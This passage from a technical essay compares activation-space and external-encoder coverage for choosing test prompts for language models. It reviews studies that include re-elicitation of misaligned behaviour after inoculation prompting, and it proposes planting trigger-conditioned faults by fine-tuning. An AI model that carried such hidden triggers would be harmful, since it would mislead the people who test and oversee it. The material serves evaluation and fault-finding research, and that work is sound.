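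EffiEval ranked the models better on GSM8K with 100 questions, but its estimates of their scores were off by 4.07 percentage points on average, compared with 2.88 for random selection. The differences in the other rows are small, and the external encoder did best on ARC. The larger MMLU selection included all 57 subjects, but it contained nearly 15 per cent of the benchmark, so a random sample of that size would very probably have included them too.

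When Qwen2.5-7B rather than Llama selected the 2,082 MMLU questions, the correlation fell to 0.969, lower than with random selection. Wang and colleagues attribute this to some of the selected questions being so easy that they don't distinguish between models.

EffiEval did worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which used smaller selections and many more models. On GSM8K with 20 questions, its correlation was 0.797, compared with 0.815 for random selection and 0.872 for RepCore. Across all five benchmarks and sizes from 10 to 50, EffiEval averaged 0.766 and random selection 0.818. EffiEval did slightly beat RepCore on two benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that activation patterns transfer unreliably between models with different architectures. None of their baselines used an external encoder, so their results do not show whether RepCore would beat clustering the questions by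 their text.

A tester with one target model could avoid the transfer problem by computing coverage on that model, but this coverage may not help find faults. Wang and colleagues also sampled equal numbers of questions that the selecting model had answered correctly and incorrectly, and found no significant difference in how many neurons the two groups activated. They present this as an advantage, because selection should not favour questions that a model gets right or wrong, and they warn that choosing the questions on which models differ most could bias an evaluation. Both points are reasonable for estimating a fair average, but a tester looking for faults would want evidence that the selected set exposes more of them, which this result does not provide.

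## Checking whether the target model's space beats an external encoder

Measuring coverage inside the target model is worth the extra work if test sets that score well there find more distinct faults than those that score well with an external encoder. The language-model experiments described so far can't show this, because Wei and colleagues did not compare RACC with an external encoder and RepCore's baselines did not include one. The closest comparisons come from image classifiers, but they varied other things besides the vector space.

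### Evidence from image classifiers

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared geometric diversity with seven criteria computed from the tested network: neuron coverage, four of the *DeepGauge* criteria and both versions of surprise coverage. They computed geometric diversity from the features of VGG-16, a separate image network trained on 14 million images. For each of six combinations of dataset and network, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. The datasets contained images of digits, clothes, house numbers and everyday objects.

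They wanted to count distinct faults instead of misclassified images, since many images fail for the same reason:

1. Collect the images that the tested network misclassifies.
2. Describe each one by its 512 VGG-16 features, its true class and the class that the network wrongly chose.
3. Reduce these descriptions to fewer dimensions, look for dense clusters, and discard images that belong to none.
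4. Treat each cluster as one fault. A test set finds the fault if it contains at least one image from the cluster.

This gave between 85 and 187 faults per combination. To check that a cluster had a common cause, they retrained two of the networks with 85 per cent of the cluster added to the training data, and repeated this for each of the ten largest clusters. The retrained networks correctly classified 67 and 69 per cent of the cluster's remaining images, but only 28 and 30 per cent of the images in other clusters.

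The table shows how often each score had a statistically significant positive rank correlation with the number of faults, out of 30 combinations of dataset, network and set size.

| Score | Significant positive correlations |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity (VGG-16 features) | 30 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, LSA | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
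| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, DSA | 0 |

Geometric diversity correlated with faults consistently but not strongly, averaging 0.31 over four of the six combinations. Top-k coverage had the highest average of the other seven measures, at 0.17. With 60 test sets, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant, so counting significant results makes the gap look larger than it is. On one of the photograph networks, top-k coverage had correlations of 0.36, 0.28 and 0.27 for sets of 200, 300 and 400 images, and geometric diversity had 0.32, 0.25 and 0.31.

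Geometric diversity was also three to five times faster to compute than surprise coverage, although every score took only seconds. Its computation time doesn't depend on the size of the tested network. This matters more for language models, because a small encoder can process a prompt with much less computation than a large target model.

A weakness of the study is that the diversity score and the fault count both rely on VGG-16, so neither would reflect a difference between images that VGG-16 does not capture. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked a related concern, that varied test sets simply reach more clusters of every kind. They clustered the whole test dataset for two of the networks and counted how many clusters each test set reached. None of the eight correlations between this count and the number of faults was significantly positive. This makes the main result more credible, but a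 fault count that did not use VGG-16 would have been a stronger test.

The same check is evidence against cell-based coverage. The number of data clusters that a test set reaches is essentially a cell coverage score, and it did not predict faults, even though geometric diversity in the same space did. A tester with a good vector space could still lose most of its value by choosing the wrong metric.

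These results count against neuron criteria, because the study used ordinary images, compared sets of equal size and tried to count distinct faults. They are much weaker evidence about whole hidden states. Geometric diversity compares whole vectors, while neuron coverage and the *DeepGauge* criteria treat neurons one at a time, and surprise coverage reduces each image to a single number. A fair comparison would compute geometric diversity on the tested network's own activations as well. VGG-16 was also far more capable than the networks it helped to test, which classified only 83 to 88 per cent of images correctly. A target language model is usually more capable than the external encoder, so it may represent differences that a small encoder misses.

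In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl found some evidence in favour of the tested network's activations. For the external space, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (here seven) and rebuilds the image from them. They divided the range of each number into five or six intervals, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. They then went through a large pool of images in random order and kept an image only if it raised the coverage score, up to a fixed maximum.

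Surprise coverage based on DSA, which starts from distances between whole activation vectors, was the most effective criterion on digits and photographs. One photograph network misclassified 17.8 per cent of the images selected this way, compared with 11.6 per cent of those selected using the autoencoder's space and 11.2 per cent of those selected at random. The autoencoder's space did best on a driving task, where one network made large errors on up to 40.0 per cent of the selected images, compared with 17.1 per cent for random selection. DSA was not tested on that task because it needs classes and the network predicts a steering angle.

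Byun and colleagues counted failures rather than the faults that cause them, so their results can't show which space reveals more faults, but they do show that the better space can depend on the task. They also found that ordering images by the tested network's uncertainty worked better on average than any coverage criterion. The same photograph network misclassified 43.3 per cent of the images it was most uncertain about. Evaluations of new coverage measures should therefore compare them with uncertainty ordering as well as random selection.

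### Evidence from language models

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that scores language-model test sets in both spaces and compares the faults they find. Two studies compare the spaces for other purposes.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Inoculation prompting tries to prevent this by using a system prompt that requests the bad behaviour during training and removing it afterwards. The model then mostly behaves well, but some system prompts bring the bad behaviour back. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1 per cent of the time with the training prompt.

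Kwon and colleagues tried many system prompts and compared two possible predictors of how strongly each one brings the behaviour back. The first was the similarity between the hidden state at the last input token and the average hidden state for the training examples. The second was the similarity between the system prompt and the training prompt, measured by BGE, an external encoder. They also studied a harmless behaviour, writing in capital letters. The table gives the rank correlations.

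| Behaviour | Model | Hidden states | External encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative correlations probably arise because some of the prompts told the model not to use capitals. An encoder is likely to place such a prompt close to one that asks for capitals, because the two share a topic and many words, but the model should respond to them in opposite ways. Prompts A and C likewise have nearly the same text but lead to different answers about opioids.

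The comparison was not quite even. The hidden states reflected both the system prompt and a user's question, while the encoder received only the system prompt. Kwon and colleagues also picked the layer with the highest correlation, apparently using separate prompts, whereas the encoder had no such setting. Both models come from one family. More importantly, the researchers measured the distance to a trigger they already knew, and a tester who wants coverage doesn't know where the triggers are. Still, for system prompts, distances in activation space tracked behaviour much better than distances between texts, and any coverage score computed from hidden states relies on that.

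The other study is about training data. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, wanted a diversity score that predicts how well a model will do on unfamiliar benchmarks after training on a dataset. They represented each training example by its loss gradient, the direction in which the example would push a model's weights. For an input $x$ with answer $y$, the vector is

$$g(x,y) = \frac{-\nabla \log P(y \mid x)}{\lVert \nabla \log P(y \mid x) \rVert}.$$

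A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so G-Vendi first compresses each gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection. It then computes the Vendi score of the compressed gradients. The baseline is the Vendi score of the same datasets, computed with vectors from an external encoder.

Across more than 300 training runs, G-Vendi predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the encoder did. With dataset size held fixed, the rank correlation with performance in mathematics was 0.899 for G-Vendi and 0.754 for the encoder. For deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it was 0.893 for G-Vendi and 0.841 for the encoder.

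Jung and colleagues also built two sets of mathematics problems to see where the scores conflict. One set had many kinds of reasoning but few of the fictional personas used to vary the subject matter, and the other had few kinds of reasoning but many personas. The table gives the results for 10,000 problems.

| Dataset | Performance after training | G-Vendi | Vendi with encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
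| Varied reasoning | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| Varied personas | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |

The encoder gave the higher score to the dataset that produced the worse model, presumably because the score reflected the variety of topics and phrasing.

This comparison isolates the effect of the vector space better than the image studies, because it uses the same formula with both kinds of vector. But Jung and colleagues took the gradients from an off-the-shelf model with half a billion parameters, not from the models they were training, so the small model was an external encoder too. The result suggests that vectors should reflect how a language model handles an example, but not that they have to come from the target model. It also concerns learning rather than faults. Finally, computing a gradient requires an answer, which a tester may not have before running the target model.

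### A validation that a team could run

A team with access to a target model could settle the question for its own use by comparing both spaces on the same test sets. In outline:

1. Split a collection of real system prompts by operator. Use one part as the reference set, to define the cells and to choose the layer and the encoder. Keep the other part as a held-out pool of candidate tests.
2. Run the target model on every prompt in the pool with the same user messages, several times each. Record the hidden states, and encode the same conversations with the external encoder.
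3. Ask judges who cannot see the coverage scores to mark the failures and group them by cause.
4. Draw many test sets of equal size from the pool, for example 1,000 sets of 50 prompts.
5. Score every set in both spaces with the same formula and the same number of cells.
6. For each space, compute the rank correlation between the score and the number of distinct faults.

Splitting by operator matters because a company may have several versions of one prompt. If some were in the reference set and others in the pool, the cells would fit the pool better than they would fit prompts from new operators.

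The team compares the two correlations by subtracting one from the other:

$$\Delta = \rho(\text{coverage}_{\text{act}}, F) - \rho(\text{coverage}_{\text{ext}}, F).$$

Here $F$ is the number of distinct faults that a test set finds. A positive $\Delta$ favours activation space.

The four example prompts show how this works. Suppose that under A, B and C the model tells customers to double up after a missed dose. Under C it also gives opioid figures to anyone, and under D it won't help a customer report a stolen card. The external encoder puts A, B and C in one cell and D in another, while activation space has separate cells for C and D. There are six possible test sets of two prompts:

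| Test set | Cells reached, external encoder | Cells reached, activation space | Distinct faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B, C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A, D | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, D | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C, D | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The rank correlation with faults is 0.58 for the external encoder and 0.77 for activation space, so $\Delta$ is 0.19.

Distinguishing a real $\Delta$ from noise requires many test sets. With 60, as in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' study, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.13. With 1,000, it is about 0.03. Extra sets take almost no extra work, since the team has already run and judged every prompt in the pool. But they all draw on the same prompts and faults, so they can't show whether the result would hold for other prompts and faults. The team should also recompute $\Delta$ with random groups of operators and faults left out, and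 see whether its sign changes.

Random test sets may also be too similar in coverage. If there are 100 equally likely cells, sets of 50 prompts reach 39.5 cells on average, and about 95 per cent of them reach between 35 and 44. The correlation is then weak evidence about sets with much higher or lower scores. The team should add sets chosen for high and low coverage in each space, and report the results for these sets separately.

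As a random baseline, the team can shuffle the cell labels among the prompts and recompute the correlation, which shows what to expect from a space with no useful information. Prompt length is a useful second baseline because it can predict failures by itself. The most practical comparison is between selection methods, since a tester will normally run only one test set. The team should check whether the set with the best coverage finds more faults than both a typical random set and a set chosen by the model's uncertainty.

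The team needs to group the failures without using either space. If it clustered them by their hidden states, test sets spread out in activation space would tend to reach more clusters, whether or not the clusters had separate causes. Judges can instead read the failures and propose causes. To check a proposed cause, the team can fix some of the failures attributed to it, by retraining the model or changing an instruction, and see whether the rest disappear.

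Judging the responses will take the most work. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025), which set out to compare distance measures by how quickly they lead to failures, used 46 prompt templates from datasets with example answers, so a program could mark the outputs. Real system prompts rarely come with correct answers. Running each of the 700 prompts in the pool 10 times with each of 50 user messages would produce 350,000 responses to judge. A language model could judge most of these if people checked a sample.

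Planted faults make the count more reliable because the team knows the causes in advance. Some team members fine-tune a copy of the target model to behave badly whenever the system prompt meets a certain condition, such as mentioning weekend opening hours. Others, who don't know the conditions, measure coverage. The models in Kwon and colleagues' study work somewhat like this.

The faults should be neither too common nor too rare. If 2 per cent of the pool triggers a given fault, a random set of 50 prompts has a 64 per cent chance of finding it. With 20 such faults, random sets find 12.7 on average, which leaves room for a better method. If 10 per cent of the pool triggered each fault, random sets would find nearly all 20, and no method could do much better.

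The conditions should also vary. Some could depend on one sentence, as in prompt C, and others on the topic or on a combination of instructions. If every condition were a single added sentence, the test's design might favour activation space. A planted fault can also leave an unusually clear mark in the activations, as the white square did in the digit network. The team should therefore report planted and natural faults separately and give more weight to the natural ones.

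### Situations that the target model confuses

Even without experiments, we can object that a coverage score based on the target model's hidden states would hide gaps where the model has a fault. If the model fails to distinguish two situations, their hidden states will be similar, so the score will count one as covering the other.

Suppose a fifth system prompt, E, sets up a pharmacy for pets, but the model ignores this and gives doses for people. Its hidden states for E are close to those for A, so a test set with A appears to cover E. It does cover E in the sense that the model responds the same way under both prompts. But the response that is right under A is dangerous under E, so a tester who has seen only A will not find the fault. Response divergence has the same problem. Such confusion may be common, since Zhao and colleagues found that many of the harmful requests that some models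 answer have hidden states similar to those of harmless requests.

The objection is weaker for full hidden states than for projections onto a few directions. A model can carry information that it doesn't use, so the hidden states for E may still show that the prompt mentions animals, especially in early layers. A projection onto the refusal direction would discard that information. Reading another layer or keeping more directions might separate E from A, but it would also bring back differences that don't matter.

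An external encoder would probably separate E from A, because E is about dogs and cats and differs from A throughout. But encoders can also fail: they may miss the sentence about clinicians in C, and the encoder in Jung and colleagues' study ranked the less useful dataset higher. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses encoder-based measures only as a secondary check, because they can reflect wording rather than meaning and depend on the encoder and the threshold.

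The two kinds of blind spot are different, which is the main reason to require coverage in both spaces. With the five prompts, suppose the encoder's cells are {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}, and the cells in activation space are {A, B, E}, {C} and {D}:

| Test set | Coverage, external encoder | Coverage, activation space |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| A, D, E | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| C, D, E | 3/3 | 3/3 |

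A tester who used only activation space could leave out E, and one who used only the encoder could leave out C. Requiring full coverage in both spaces means including C and E, but the tester could still leave out both A and B, because E shares their cell in activation space and C shares their cell in the encoder's space. To avoid this, the tester could cover every combination of cells that occurs in the reference set. A and B share one of the four combinations here. With 100 cells in each space there could be up to 10,000 combinations, so this is practical only with few cells. Otherwise the tester can report the two scores separately.

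Pairs of prompts that are close in one space but far apart in the other are also worth reading. If two prompts are close in the encoder's space but far apart in activation space, a small change in the text may have changed the model's behaviour, as with A and C. In the opposite case, as with A and E, the model may be failing to distinguish prompts that differ in an important way. Many of these pairs will be harmless, such as a prompt and its translation. But the tester can find them without judging any responses, and they give the tester specific prompts to test.

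There is a precedent for combining an external space with information from the tested model. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, selected test images with a search that pursued two goals. The first was geometric diversity in VGG-16 features. The second was the tested network's uncertainty, measured as

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$. The diversity term helps to prevent the search from choosing many uncertain images that fail for the same reason. This method was up to 4 percentage points better at finding faults than the next-best method, and it did best consistently, while the order of the other methods varied. The study counted faults with VGG-16 clusters, which may have helped. It also used the tested network's outputs, not its hidden states, so it supports combining two sources of information but not this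 particular combination.

### New versions of the target model

Retraining a model changes its hidden states, so cells and directions computed for one version may not fit the next. In principle, one model's hidden states could all be rotated copies of another's while both models give identical responses. Distances between prompts would be the same in both models, but cell centres computed for the first would be in the wrong places for the second.

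Neuron coverage is even more sensitive to such changes. Byun and colleagues describe two networks with different activation functions. If every neuron's output is always positive, a single input can bring neuron coverage close to 100 per cent at a threshold of zero. If outputs can also be negative, the same test set will score much lower, for reasons unrelated to how thorough it is.

A tester should run the reference set through each new version of the target model and compute the cells again. This takes little compute, but the new score is not directly comparable with the old one. If a test set's coverage falls from 75 to 60 per cent after an update, the new version may distinguish prompts that the old one treated alike, in which case the tests have a real gap. The score may also have fallen only because k-means placed the cell borders differently. Repeating k-means with several random starts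 shows how much of the change could come from the borders alone.

An external encoder gives the same prompts the same score even when the target model changes, so a developer can use it to compare test sets across model versions, and an outside tester can use it to compare models from different companies. The tester has to keep the encoder and the reference set fixed, which may be difficult if the encoder is a commercial service the provider can change or withdraw.

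This stability is also a weakness, because the external score stays the same even if an update makes the model react to a sentence it used to ignore. The activation-space score might change, which would be a reason to look for new faults. The external score is therefore better for records and comparisons, and the activation-space score is better for deciding what to test in the current version.

The validation can also go out of date, because coverage in activation space may stop predicting faults after a major update to the model. The team could then run a smaller version of the experiment with planted faults, so that it would not have to find and group all the natural failures again.

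### Choosing tests to raise the score

A correlation between coverage and faults found in random test sets doesn't guarantee that maximising coverage will find many more faults. Random sets find an average of 12.7 of the 20 planted faults, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 if the faults occur independently. If the coverage score has a correlation of 0.31 with the number of faults found, the average for geometric diversity in the image study, a test set scoring three standard deviations above the mean would find about 14.7 faults, two more than a random set. Even this gain assumes that the relationship stays linear beyond the scores of nearly all random sets.

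It may not continue, because a search for high scores tends to pick unusual prompts. Some prompts reach new cells because they represent a kind of deployment the tests had missed, and others because they have a strange layout or mix languages. Using only real system prompts limits this risk, but prompts that a program writes to fill empty cells could become as unnatural as the altered images in Harel-Canada and colleagues' study.

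A program rewarded for spread in an external encoder's space could learn to vary vocabulary without producing more distinct ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), some changes in prompt wording increased the spread of models' responses in an encoder's space. The paper does not claim that the responses contained more distinct ideas, because more varied vocabulary and sentence structure could have caused the increase.

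Another weakness of activation space is that a developer can raise the score by changing the model instead of the tests. Suppose a new version ignores the sentence about clinicians. C then moves into the same cell as A, and coverage for a test set containing only A and D rises from two of three cells to two of two. A model that distinguishes fewer situations is easier to cover. The score could rise this way without anyone intending it, whenever a developer makes a high score a condition for release and keeps the version that meets it.

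One safeguard is to choose tests in one space and measure their coverage in the other. If coverage keeps rising in activation space but stays flat in the encoder's space, someone should read the latest prompts before adding more. Those prompts may be like prompt C, or they may be nonsense that produces unusual activations.

As another safeguard, the tester can keep some recent system prompts out of selection. After testing the chosen set, the tester runs a random sample of these prompts to look for faults the set missed. If the new faults are mostly in empty cells, the tester can add prompts from those cells. If they are in cells that already count as covered, the cells are too large or the space does not represent the difference that caused the fault, and adding prompts to raise the score will not help.
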